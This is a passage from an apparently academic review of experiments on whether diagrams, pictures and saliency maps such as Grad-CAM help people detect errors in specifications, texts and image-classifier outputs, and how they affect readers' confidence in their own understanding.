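| Share of reports that matched a planted defect | 17% | 28% |

The students reported significantly fewer defects with diagrams (p = 0.006). They found slightly more of the planted defects with diagrams, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.114). One specification contained six planted defects and the other five, so the students found roughly 40% of them with diagrams and 29% without.

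Broccia and colleagues describe a similar outcome in an experiment by Ghafory. Students who had use case and activity diagrams as well as text reported fewer faults overall, and fewer incorrect ones, than students who had only text. They found a similar number of real faults in less time. This summary may be unreliable, because Broccia and colleagues reverse Albayrak's result in the same paragraph, describing more reports when diagrams were present.

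False reports fell when inspectors had diagrams, but correct reports did not fall in either experiment. This suggests that inspectors may have become better at telling defects from acceptable requirements, rather than simply more reluctant to object. One possible reason is that inspectors can use a picture of the whole system to answer questions that would otherwise lead to a complaint. For example, an inspector who reads that "the manager approves the order" might object that nobody has said who the manager is, then drop the objection after seeing the manager in the diagram.

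Albayrak's figures have other, less flattering explanations. Inspectors had 30 minutes for each specification, and one specification grew from two pages to six when it included diagrams, so they may have had less time to write complaints. The written explanation also contained sentences they could object to. Some of the unmatched reports may also have been correct. Broccia and colleagues had to extend their own list of defects after students found valid ones that the researchers had missed.

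The comparison was also unbalanced, because one class of 13 students saw the diagrams with the first specification and another class of 22 saw them with the second. Differences between the classes or the specifications could have affected the result. The reduction in false reports is promising, but an interface designer should test whether it holds before relying on it.

### Replacing text with a diagram

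Experiments that add a diagram to a written specification are weak evidence about the effect of replacing the text with a diagram, and vice versa. An added diagram gives inspectors more to read, but they can still find a vague term or a missing condition in the original wording. If the diagram replaces the text, they have less to read and lose anything the diagram leaves out.

Replacing formal textual notation with diagrams gives the clearest benefit for defect detection. *An Experimental Scrutiny of Visual Design Modelling*, by Amálio, Briand and Kelsen, compared UML, which leaves many rules to a textual notation called OCL, with the Visual Contract Language (VCL), which draws them. For example, to state that corporate customers must not hold savings accounts, VCL shades the set of their savings accounts, which means that the set must be empty. The experiment ran four times with 43 participants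 in total, who were significantly better at detecting defects and understanding a given model with VCL.

But both versions contained diagrams, so the experiment compared more drawing with less. The text that VCL replaced was specialist notation, which is harder to read than ordinary sentences. Amálio and Kelsen had also helped to develop VCL. Their result suggests that a well-designed diagram can work better than formulas, but it provides little evidence about whether a diagram can work better than a clear paragraph.

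Razali, Snook and colleagues also replaced part of a mathematical notation with diagrams in *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*. Their 41 students answered questions about the specification and did not look for defects. They averaged 0.75 marks per minute with diagrams and 0.66 with notation alone, although they had only one hour of teaching on the version with diagrams and nine hours on the other.

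*Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models* (Haisjackl and Zugal, 2015) is a small study that illustrates how much comparisons between diagrams and text depend on the text used. Nine students answered questions about rules for business processes, such as that one activity must follow another. They were right 79% of the time with diagrams and 74% with text, but on one of the two processes they did better with text, at 82% against 77%. The text was a list of activities, a list of rules and a third list showing which rules applied to which activities. It was a poor representative of written language because readers had to combine the three lists in their heads.

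Programming languages are a tougher comparison, because programmers have spent years learning to read code. In LabVIEW, a commercial visual language, a program looks like a circuit diagram. Green, Petre and Bellamy compared two LabVIEW notations with two textual ones in 1991, using small programs with conditional logic. One program selected a cooking method according to whether the food was leafy, green, hairy or cold. A *forward question* gave the properties and asked for the cooking method, while a *backward question* gave the method and asked which properties would lead to it.

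According to Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames (1997), in *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements*, the participants in that experiment were five programmers with at least six months' experience of LabVIEW. They made few errors but were significantly faster with text (p = 0.002). Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, in *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, report that answers took twice as long with the visual notations. Using the notation that suited a question helped somewhat, as cognitive fit would predict, but this effect was smaller than the overall disadvantage of the diagrams.

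In *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, Green and Petre (1992) disputed the claim that visual programs are inherently better. In part of their study, people compared two programs side by side and said whether they were the same. According to a summary by Arab (2017), comparing two texts was fastest and comparing two diagrams was slowest. Checking two versions against each other is a common way to find an error, so diagrams could slow reviewers down in this task.

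Kiper and colleagues repeated the experiment on decisions with nine programmers who had little or no LabVIEW experience, and they again did better with text than with diagrams. The programmers complained that the lines in the diagrams were hard to follow, particularly where they crossed. In a second experiment, readers could click on a box to highlight the lines leading to it. Kiper and colleagues concluded that such changes could make diagrams more useful, and that diagrams worked better for technical staff who did not program than for programmers.

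The results on speed look contradictory until one considers what the written versions were like:

| Experiment | Written version | Speed with diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Haisjackl and Zugal | Three lists that readers had to combine | Faster: 28 against 37 minutes for one process, 15 against 24 for the other |
| Razali and colleagues | About five pages of mathematical notation | More marks per minute: 0.75 against 0.66 |
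| Ghafory | Specification text, which stayed available beside the diagrams | Faster |
| Green, Petre and Bellamy | Short programs in a structured notation | About half as fast |

Diagrams saved time when the text was long or scattered but slowed readers down when it was short and well organised, as the analysis of search effort would predict. Indentation may partly explain the second result, since it shows the structure of code without lines to trace. A similar layout might make a written rationale easier to check too.

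Blackwell and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Curtis and colleagues tested nine kinds of documentation on professional programmers, who used it to understand, write, debug and modify code. Ordinary prose was the least effective kind of wording for most tasks. A restricted, code-like language in a simple sequence usually did at least as well as anything else, though a branching layout helped in some tasks that required following the order of execution. So the finding that text can beat diagrams may not apply to paragraphs of prose, which language models usually use for their explanations.

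### When text and diagram are both available

Many interfaces give a reviewer both text and a picture and let them choose which to consult. Heijstek (2012), in *Architecture design in global and model-centric software development*, studied this situation with Kühne and Chaudron. They gave 47 people four software designs, each described by one page of text and one page of diagrams, and asked questions about them. For each participant, two designs had a detailed diagram and a shortened text, and two had the reverse. Participants had to judge whether the documents supported an answer, but they weren't looking for defects.

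Participants answered an average of 7.70 out of 12 questions correctly when the text was more detailed and 7.35 when the diagram was. Neither this difference nor the difference in time taken was significant. Diagrams were not better for questions about how the parts of a system connect, though Heijstek had expected them to be.

The documents people chose to use made more difference. Cameras recorded where participants looked, and 62% relied mainly on the diagrams. These people answered faster, but those who relied more on text gave more correct answers. The text readers also tended to be more experienced, but after adjusting for experience, native language and self-rated modelling skill, Heijstek still estimated that someone who looked only at text would get about 1.2 more answers right than someone who looked only at diagrams. Reading the text may not have caused this difference, since careful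 people may prefer text.

Two of the questions included what Heijstek calls a "false friend", a detail that resembled an answer but wasn't one. One asked whether a system could ignore a certain type of message. Neither document described this ability, but the diagram contained a function called "ignoreMessage" in an unrelated part of the design. People with more industrial experience were less likely to be misled. Reviewers face a similar task when they read a plausible explanation, since they have to notice when a relevant-looking detail doesn't support the conclusion.

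In the practice question, the text and the diagram contradicted each other. Fifteen percent of participants looked only at the diagram, so they could not have noticed. Among those who looked at both, only 35% preferred the answer in the text, even though the text was more detailed. Many said they had seen the contradiction and deliberately chosen the diagram. Showing two versions of an explanation can therefore expose an error without leading people to the right answer. A single practice question cannot show whether people generally trust diagrams more or whether these participants just found this one more convincing.

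### Defects that readers of diagrams miss

People can also overlook contradictions within a set of diagrams. Lange and Chaudron gave UML models with defects to 111 students and 48 practitioners. Sharif and colleagues, citing that research, report that 96% of participants detected a class that did not appear in the sequence diagram, but only 10% noticed that the model defined the same class more than once.

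A reader can find the absent class by looking for each name in the other diagram. When one class has two definitions, each may look normal, and the reader has to remember the first on reaching the second. The absent class leaves a visible gap and was detected more often, which fits the earlier prediction. But there was no text version for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures whether diagrams made either fault easier or harder to find. The figures do show that an average detection rate can depend almost entirely on which defects the researchers planted.

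Heijstek reports that Lange and Chaudron also found that knowledge of the subject strongly reduced detection of one type of defect. He suggests that knowledgeable readers fill a gap with what they expect. A cashier reading a diagram of a shop's till might mentally supply a missing payment step, while someone unfamiliar with shops would ask when the customer pays. Expertise may therefore make a reviewer worse at noticing omissions, even if it makes them better at recognising false statements.

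### How far the results apply beyond students

Most of the inspectors were students without much inspection experience. In Broccia and colleagues' sample, 42% rated their experience at 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, and nobody chose 5. Students may miss defects that a professional would catch with either format, which would make it harder to detect a difference between the formats.

The limited evidence from professionals doesn't suggest that diagrams would work much better for them. Heijstek's sample included 12 professional developers, and he found the same result when he compared text and diagrams for them alone, though a group of 12 could reveal only a large difference. More experienced participants used the text more. The five programmers who were slower with LabVIEW diagrams already used LabVIEW, so unfamiliarity with the notation can't be the whole explanation. Petre (1995), in *Why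 looking isn't always seeing*, argues that the choice between text and pictures matters less than whether a notation follows the conventions that experts expect. Blackwell and colleagues report that electronics experts used the grouping of related parts on a diagram, while LabVIEW programmers seemed not to notice such groupings.

Professional programmers may also be the wrong comparison for many people who review AI outputs. A doctor or loan officer who checks a model's reasoning knows the subject but may never have read code. The closest group in these experiments is probably the technical staff tested by Kiper and colleagues who didn't program. Diagrams suited this group better than they suited programmers.

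The materials in these experiments are even less typical of ordinary review than the participants are. Broccia and colleagues' specification for Arkanoid contained 96 violations in 10 requirements, and the students knew their task was to find them. Someone reviewing a fairly accurate model may see dozens of correct outputs before a wrong one. A modest increase in false reports could then waste more time than a diagram saves. None of these experiments measured whether people keep looking carefully when errors are rare.

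## How pictures affect readers' judgement of their own understanding

A reviewer also has to decide when to stop looking, and most people stop once they feel they have understood. Ball (2014) gives the example of a student memorising labelled diagrams from a textbook, who moves on from each diagram once they think they have learned it well enough. If they are wrong, they move on too soon. Similarly, a reviewer who wrongly feels they have understood why a model called the church a lighthouse could stop before looking at the belfry.

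*Metacomprehension accuracy* is how closely readers' judgements of their understanding match their test results. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, predict after each one how well they will do on a test of it, and then take the tests.

### Absolute and relative accuracy

Suppose Ana and Ben each read four texts about the body and get the same scores, but make different predictions:

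| Text | Test score | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Lungs | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Kidneys | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Nerves | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| **Average gap** | | **20 points** | **10 points** |
| **Correlation with scores** | | **1** | **0** |

*Absolute accuracy* is the average size of the gap between prediction and score, and Ben does better on this measure. *Relative accuracy* is the correlation between one person's predictions and that person's scores. Ana's is perfect because she is overconfident by the same amount every time. If she has time to reread one text, she will choose the one on nerves, where she is weakest. Ben predicted the same score for that text as for the one on the heart, where he is strongest, so he can't use his predictions to decide which of the two to reread.

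Researchers often prefer to measure relative accuracy, the correlation between a reader's predicted and actual scores across texts, because a hard test makes everyone look overconfident, however well they judge their own understanding. But a correlation across four texts is a rough measure, and it is undefined for a reader who predicts the same score each time. Readers are generally bad at predicting which texts they will score higher on. Jaeger and Fiorella (2024), in *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals*, put the usual correlation for texts without pictures at about 0.20 to 0.30.

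### What readers base their judgements on

The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in 1997 that people cannot directly observe how well they have learned something, so they infer it from cues. Some cues come from trying to understand, such as whether the reader could explain the topic to a friend. Researchers call these *representation-based cues* because they reflect the reader's mental model. *Heuristic cues* come from general beliefs, such as "I'm bad at science" or "this topic is familiar", and usually predict test scores less well.

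Readers' belief that pictures help people learn may affect how they judge their own understanding. *Student's metamemory knowledge about the impact of stereoscopic three‐dimensional presentations* (Dunlosky, Dudley and colleagues, 2019) describes how Serra and Dunlosky (2010) tested this with a six-paragraph text about lightning storms. Students who saw a diagram with each paragraph judged that they had learned more than students who saw only text, and in the first experiment they did score higher. The second experiment added a group whose pictures did not improve their scores, yet these students rated their learning as highly as those with useful diagrams. Relative accuracy did not differ between the groups, so the belief seems to have raised students' ratings without making them worse at telling which parts of the text they had learned better.

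Believing that pictures help does no harm when they do help. Dunlosky and colleagues played 90 students a lecture on the cavities of the brain. Some students only heard the lecture, while others also saw a two- or three-dimensional video showing where each cavity was. Those who had only the lecture expected to name 33% of the cavities and named 12%. Those who saw the three-dimensional video expected to name 48% and named 43%, so they were more confident but overestimated their scores by much less. The test required students to label cavities in a video, which put the lecture-only group at a disadvantage. In a second experiment, students expected to do better after the three-dimensional video than after the two-dimensional one, but their scores did not differ significantly.

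### Decorative pictures and diagrams

Decorative pictures seem to harm readers' judgement of their own understanding the most. *Seductive Images and Metacomprehension of Science Texts* (Jaeger and Wiley, 2010) reports that both conceptual images and "seductive" ones, which are interesting but irrelevant, improved comprehension. Yet readers with the seductive images were worse than readers without images at telling which texts they had understood. In experiments Jaeger and Wiley published in 2014, readers were also less accurate at this with decorative images. Conceptual images made no difference to accuracy compared with text alone, unless the researchers prompted students to explain the material to themselves.

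Jaeger and Fiorella examined conceptual diagrams in four studies. Students read four science texts, with or without a diagram at the bottom of each page that repeated part of the text. They then predicted how many test questions they would get right and rated how well they could draw the process and, in all but the last study, explain the topic to a friend. Finally, they took multiple-choice tests that required them to connect different parts of the text.

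| Study | Students and subject | Relative accuracy with diagrams | Absolute accuracy with diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 163, biology | Lower for drawing; no significant difference for tests or explaining | No difference |
| 2 | 48, chemistry | Lower for drawing, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06); no difference for tests or explaining | Worse for drawing |
| 3 | 115, chemistry | Lower for tests; no significant difference for drawing | Worse for drawing, judged against a drawing test |

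The remaining study, 1b, had 47 students and no comprehension test. It asked only what students had based their ratings on.

Diagrams never improved multiple-choice scores in these studies, and they never made students' judgements more accurate. They made judgements about drawing less accurate in two studies and judgements about test performance less accurate in the third, so it would be unwise to rely on any single result in the table. A student who has just seen a diagram may be right to think they could redraw it and still fail questions that require inference, which could explain the drawing results in studies 1a and 2. Only study 3 had students make the drawings, and there the diagrams did not significantly affect relative accuracy for drawing. They raised students' expectations for both tests, but multiple-choice scores stayed the same.

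The cues that students reported using to judge their understanding suggest how this might happen. In study 3, students without diagrams who said they had relied on their grasp or memory of the text were much more accurate than those who cited interest or familiarity. Among students with diagrams, the two groups were equally accurate. Jaeger and Fiorella suggest that a diagram makes the material feel easy, and that students mistake this ease for understanding. If so, asking people whether they have really understood would not help much, because they would sincerely answer yes. However, the evidence is thin, because the difference between the two conditions was significant with one type of correlation but not with another, and people may not know what they base their judgements on.

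### Brain images and failed replications

In *Neuroscientific information bias in metacomprehension*, Ikeda, Kitagami and colleagues (2013) had people read about brain-imaging research. Readers who saw brain images with the text rated their understanding higher than readers who saw only the text, but scored no better on a test. In a second experiment, brain images produced higher ratings than bar graphs, again with no difference in scores. Video can similarly raise people's confidence in a practical skill. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes an experiment in which people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident that they could land one themselves, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

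A related and more famous finding has replicated poorly. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that people agreed more with a news article about detecting lies with brain scans when a brain image accompanied it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment ten times with the same article and 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26.

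Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience language made bad explanations more satisfying. They found the effect again, at 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. This result cannot be compared directly with their result for pictures, because the article in the picture experiment already contained neuroscience language. The two results still suggest that a technical-sounding sentence can be at least as persuasive as a technical-looking picture.

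Later research has complicated the negative result. Medical Xpress (2018) reports an experiment by Im and colleagues in which people found popular articles about education more credible when neuroscience findings came with a colourful brain image. *Making sense of research on the neuroimage bias* describes early studies that confirmed the bias, then repeated failures to find it, then newer studies in which it reappears under certain circumstances. These findings don't directly contradict Ikeda and colleagues, since agreeing with an article is different from feeling that one understands it. But Ikeda and colleagues' result comes from two experiments, and the mixed findings on the better-known neuroimage bias are a reason to want more experiments.

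### When pictures improve monitoring

In Scherer, Verkühlen and Dutke's second experiment, related photographs brought students' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which is an exception to the usual pattern. Timing may be part of the reason. The students in this experiment rated their confidence while answering each question, after trying to retrieve the answer, and students who have just failed to retrieve an answer are unlikely to think they understand the material. Jaeger and Fiorella's students made their predictions before trying any questions.

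Prompts to self-explain work similarly, by making readers attempt something they can fail at. Jaeger and Fiorella describe a 2011 experiment by Jaeger and Wiley that told students to explain what each part of a diagram meant, ask themselves questions about its arrows, and connect it with the text. These students judged their understanding more accurately than students who saw decorative images and considered whether the images were useful. Both the pictures and the instructions differed between the groups, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompts alone. The 2014 experiments are better evidence because conceptual images improved accuracy only when students had to explain.

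A self-explanation prompt for the photograph of the church might be "What would the highlighted tower contain if it belonged to a lighthouse?" Someone who tries to answer will probably think of a lamp and look for one.

Drawing has produced similar benefits. In *Scaffolding self-regulated learning from causal-relations texts*, students who completed diagrams of causes and effects judged their understanding more accurately on both the relative and the absolute measure. In *Benefits from Sketching When Learning From Geoscience Texts* (Wiley, Griffin and George, 2020), students who did not sketch had poor comprehension and monitoring when only some of the topics had illustrations. Prompts to sketch while reading improved both.

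A general belief that pictures help understanding could explain why illustrating only some topics is a problem. If Ana added 20 points to all four predictions because all four texts had pictures, her relative accuracy would still be 1. If only the texts on kidneys and nerves had pictures, her predictions would become 90, 80, 90 and 80, and the correlation would fall to 0.45. She could no longer tell from her predictions which text to reread. An interface that shows pictures with only some model outputs might similarly mislead reviewers about which outputs need a second look.

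### Rejecting false statements

In all these experiments, readers judge their understanding of material that is broadly true. In an experiment closer to error detection, 36 engineering students in Lund had to accept or reject eight statements about vector calculus. Sixteen students saw the statements without graphs, and 20 saw them with graphs. The graphs were correct, but five of the statements were false.

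Students answered correctly 56% of the time with graphs and 52% without, which is not a significant difference. But they were significantly more likely to accept a statement as true when they had graphs. Their accuracy was higher with graphs only on true statements, as one would expect if the graphs mainly changed their bias towards accepting statements. Solution times were almost identical, at about 91 seconds.

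The effect varied widely between problems. For one true statement, the graph showed a sphere that made the solution almost visible, and correct answers rose from 25% to 70%. For one false statement about a formula relating what is created inside a volume to what flows out of it, correct rejections fell from 38% to 10%. While thinking aloud, 60% of students with the graph said something like "this must be correct", compared with 19% of those without it. They seem to have recognised that the graph was right and taken this as evidence that the statement was too. The doctors in Kayser and colleagues' haemorrhage case may have made the same mistake when accurate observations led them to accept a wrong finding.

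Students did better the longer they looked at the statement, but time spent on the graph made no difference. Those who answered correctly also tended to look back and forth between the statement and the graph more often (p = 0.08). The sample was small, the students had only two minutes per problem, and they rarely had to show that something was false in their courses. Still, the result agrees with a 2013 finding by Isberner and colleagues that graphs made conflicting information in a science text seem more plausible. Unlike the diagram in Heijstek's practice question, the pictures in these two studies did not contradict the text, so the studies provide little evidence about how well people detect such contradictions.

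### From students to reviewers

Several experiments support the claim that a picture can make people feel they have understood more without improving their scores. We can only infer that a saliency map would affect a reviewer the same way. Textbook diagrams are familiar and easy to read, while a heat map over an X-ray may be neither. Michael and colleagues speculate that brain images had so little effect because most people could not connect them to anything they knew. A saliency map could have equally little effect on reviewers.

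It is also an inference that people are led to accept an output by feeling that they understand its explanation. A person can reject a bad argument because they understand it. The Lund experiment best supports this step, but its graphs illustrated the mathematics and did not explain how anyone had reached the statement. It is a further guess that reviewers would then stop checking sooner. Students choose how long to study, but a reviewer's time may depend on a quota or the interface, and someone whose job is to find faults may keep looking even when everything seems clear.

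Most of these experiments compare text with text plus a picture, so they cannot show that pictures inflate readers' confidence more than other additions would. Adding a few fluent sentences might raise it just as much. If so, a written rationale would be as likely as a saliency map to make readers overconfident.

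## What reviewers can detect with saliency maps

Researchers have also tested saliency maps directly on people. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used image classifiers that are now out of date, so their numbers are of historical interest. But the techniques that produced the maps are still in use. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) notes that researchers have extended the best-known family of these techniques from convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

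### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM belongs to this family, and more than half of the experiments in Müller's review used it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016). These networks pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last layer produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds to each part of the image. One filter might respond to towers and another to foliage, though nobody chooses these features in advance. The rest of the network uses the feature maps to compute a score for each label.

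Grad-CAM estimates which squares of the grid raised the score for one chosen label. It first calculates how much the score would change if filter k responded slightly more strongly in a given square. It then averages this over all the squares to get a single weight for the filter:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the label's score, Aₖ(i, j) is the response of filter k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of squares. The second step adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces any negative total with zero:

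L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

In a hypothetical example, a network with two filters and a grid of four squares scores the photograph of the church for the label "lighthouse". The rates of change for the tower filter are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Those for the foliage filter are −0.1, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.1, which average −0.2, so foliage counts against the label.

| Square | Tower filter | Foliage filter | Weighted sum | Value on the map |
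|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 |

Software then stretches the grid over the photograph and colours the high values red. The reviewer sees a red patch at the top left that fades towards the bottom. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues described had grids of 14 by 14 squares, so even a real map is blurry.

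### What the map leaves out

The addition in the second step discards the information about which filter responded. The 2.0 at the top left came from a tower filter, but a filter for lantern rooms or white paint could have produced the same number. A reviewer who sees the red patch therefore cannot tell whether the network wrongly detected a lantern room or treats any tower by the sea as a lighthouse.

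The map also leaves out evidence against the label. Foliage lowered the lighthouse score in both squares on the right, but they look the same as squares that had no effect on the score. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the labelled object. They also describe a second kind of map, which reverses the sign of the rates of change to mark the regions that count against a label.

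A saliency map also doesn't show how much probability the network gives the label. In one demonstration, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog and a cat made the network assign more than 99.99% probability to "airliner". The maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals, though the network now gave those labels almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as a strength of the method. It is also a warning for reviewers, because a map can look sensible even for a label that the network rates as very unlikely.

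Saliency maps are least informative when the model misses something. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) reports that when one classifier labelled malignant cases as normal with high confidence, Grad-CAM showed no relevant activation. A reviewer would have to find the tumour without help, and might take the lack of relevant activation as a sign that the tissue is normal.

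A saliency map is only moderately faithful to the model, even in what it does show. One way to check is to cover patches of an image in turn and measure how far the model's score falls. Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the results, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 for the older methods that Selvaraju and colleagues tried.

### How people read highlighted words

People can also misread a map. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in different strengths of red. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. The shading was random, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of the words.

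The shading had by far the largest influence on the ratings, as it should. But people also gave higher ratings to emotionally strong words, words in short sentences and words they saw later in the experiment. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have larger coloured boxes, and then fell. People also judged each shade against the others in the sentence, so the same red seemed less important next to a darker one.

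One participant saw a full stop shaded red but rated its importance only 3, commenting that they could see no reason why a full stop would matter. If the model had relied on full stops, it would have been faulty, and this participant would have discounted the evidence. Schuff and colleagues describe this as people replacing a hard question (what mattered to the model) with an easier one (what would matter to them).

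Word length distorted the ratings again when 25 German speakers judged a fact-checking model and when 60 people saw real importance scores instead of random ones. The other effects were less consistent. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that the surrounding words also influence the ratings. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, which makes it an easy improvement for anyone who shows reviewers highlighted text. Word length matters only for text, but people could discount implausible evidence on any kind of saliency map.

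### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

If saliency maps help people understand a classifier, they should help people predict when it will fail. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones and the classifier's answers to them. Half also saw saliency maps of these 12 examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging.

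Participants who saw saliency maps correctly predicted whether the classifier would be right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The classifier was wrong on 8 of the 14 photographs, so a person who always predicted a mistake would have scored 57%. Participants expected the classifier to be right 67% of the time. The published results imply that, across both groups, participants foresaw about 42% of the mistakes and wrongly predicted a mistake for 21% of the right outputs. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a response bias (c) of about +0.5, meaning they were reluctant to predict mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support firm conclusions about each type of outcome.

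Saliency maps changed what people noticed. When participants listed the features that the classifier used, 84% of the features named by people with maps were ones that a map can mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% for people without maps. People with maps mentioned lighting, contrast and background less often, though these can also cause mistakes. A map can't mark poor lighting, because lighting affects the whole image.

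Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, found larger effects in both directions. Their 160 participants saw photographs, each with two possible labels, and had to say which label the classifier had chosen. The classifier was right about some photographs, wrong about some ordinary ones, and wrong about some *natural adversarial images*, which are unaltered photographs that are easy for people but that the classifier confidently mislabels. One group saw saliency maps, one saw example images, one saw both, and one saw neither.

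Folke and colleagues analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of a correct answer. These are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The baseline is an adversarial image without an explanation, where the log-odds are −1.06, equivalent to a 26% chance of answering correctly. Maps add 1.01. To get their effect on another type of image, one has to add that type's interaction term: 1.01 − 0.29 = 0.72 for ordinary mistakes, and 1.01 − 1.71 = −0.70 for images that the classifier got right. Converting the log-odds back into percentages gives these estimates for a typical participant:

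| Image | Correct answers without explanation | Correct answers with maps | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% | +1.01 |
| Ordinary, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% | +0.72 |
| Ordinary, classifier right | 97% | 95% | −0.70 |

Maps helped people foresee mistakes but made them slightly worse at recognising when the classifier was right. If maps only made people more likely to expect a mistake, the log-odds of a correct judgement would rise on wrong outputs by about as much as they fell on right ones. The changes for ordinary mistakes fit this pattern almost exactly, at +0.72 and −0.70. For adversarial images, the rise exceeded the fall by 0.31, which suggests that maps also made people better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Folke and colleagues suggest that the classifier attends to strange features in these images, and that the maps show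 this.

This calculation assumes that doubt follows a logistic distribution, which is like the normal curve but with heavier tails. The usual formulas for d′ give a slightly better result for maps, with d′ rising from about 1.3 to 1.5 on ordinary mistakes and from 1.3 to 1.6 on adversarial images. In both calculations, most of the change is in response bias.

The model mislabelled two thirds of the images in this experiment, which favours people who expect errors. At the same rates, a reviewer checking 1,000 ordinary outputs, 50 of them wrong, would catch 22 errors with saliency maps and 14 without, and would raise 50 false alarms with maps and 26 without. The rates would probably differ in real review, where people see the model's label instead of having to guess it.

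### Accepting or rejecting the label

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used a task closer to ordinary review. Its 320 lay participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some saw only these, while others also saw one type of explanation. One set of photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories of mostly familiar things, and another showed 120 dog breeds.

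| Shown in addition to the label and confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training images with the predicted label | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made essentially no difference. The Extremal Perturbation maps, which are meant to show the smallest regions that preserve the classifier's score, made people significantly worse at dog breeds. People did about as well with maps of the most prominent object as with Grad-CAM, even though those maps came from separate software that had no access to the classifier and so could not reveal anything about how it chose a label. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heat maps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong.

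About two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dog breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated people's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, with right and wrong labels in their natural proportions. It was 84.8% with confidence scores alone and up to 88.8% with a heat map as well. One possible reason is that people with explanations tended to accept more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right, as most of these were. This can't fully account for the improvement, because people with the prominent-object map also improved on these photographs but tended to reject more labels. But on altered photographs of dogs, every type of explanation tended to make people agree with wrong labels.

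The three training images were more useful on ImageNet because people could compare them with the image being classified. When the classifier called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", the training images showed birds with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. The advantage also seemed to hold among 11 machine-learning researchers. The six with training images averaged 76.7% and the five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, though these groups were tiny. With dog breeds, the comparison backfired because lay people could not tell very similar breeds apart.

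Some people don't react even to an absurd saliency map. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs, most of them after seeing an AI's estimate. Some also saw a sound map from the same AI, highlighting details of the face such as the area around the eyes. Others saw a map from a second AI that had learned to use the background, or a random map that avoided the face.

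People were off by an average of 10.0 years on their own and 8.4 years with the AI's estimate. When they also saw a map, the average error was 8.0 years for sound maps, 8.5 for background maps and 8.7 for random ones, none of which differed significantly from the estimate alone. Bad maps also didn't significantly reduce how closely people followed the AI. Participants rated the sound maps 5.4 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random maps 4.7. They took slightly longer with the sound maps, at 5.9 seconds per photograph compared with 5.2 for the estimate alone.

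The AI's estimates were equally good in every group, so participants lost nothing by ignoring a bad map. One remarked that the AI did a poor job of recognising the face but that the ages sounded mostly right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoids this problem by having participants predict how an AI will classify a line graph, guided by a heat map that overlaps with the truly relevant stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants who ignore this map lose their clue to the AI's answer.

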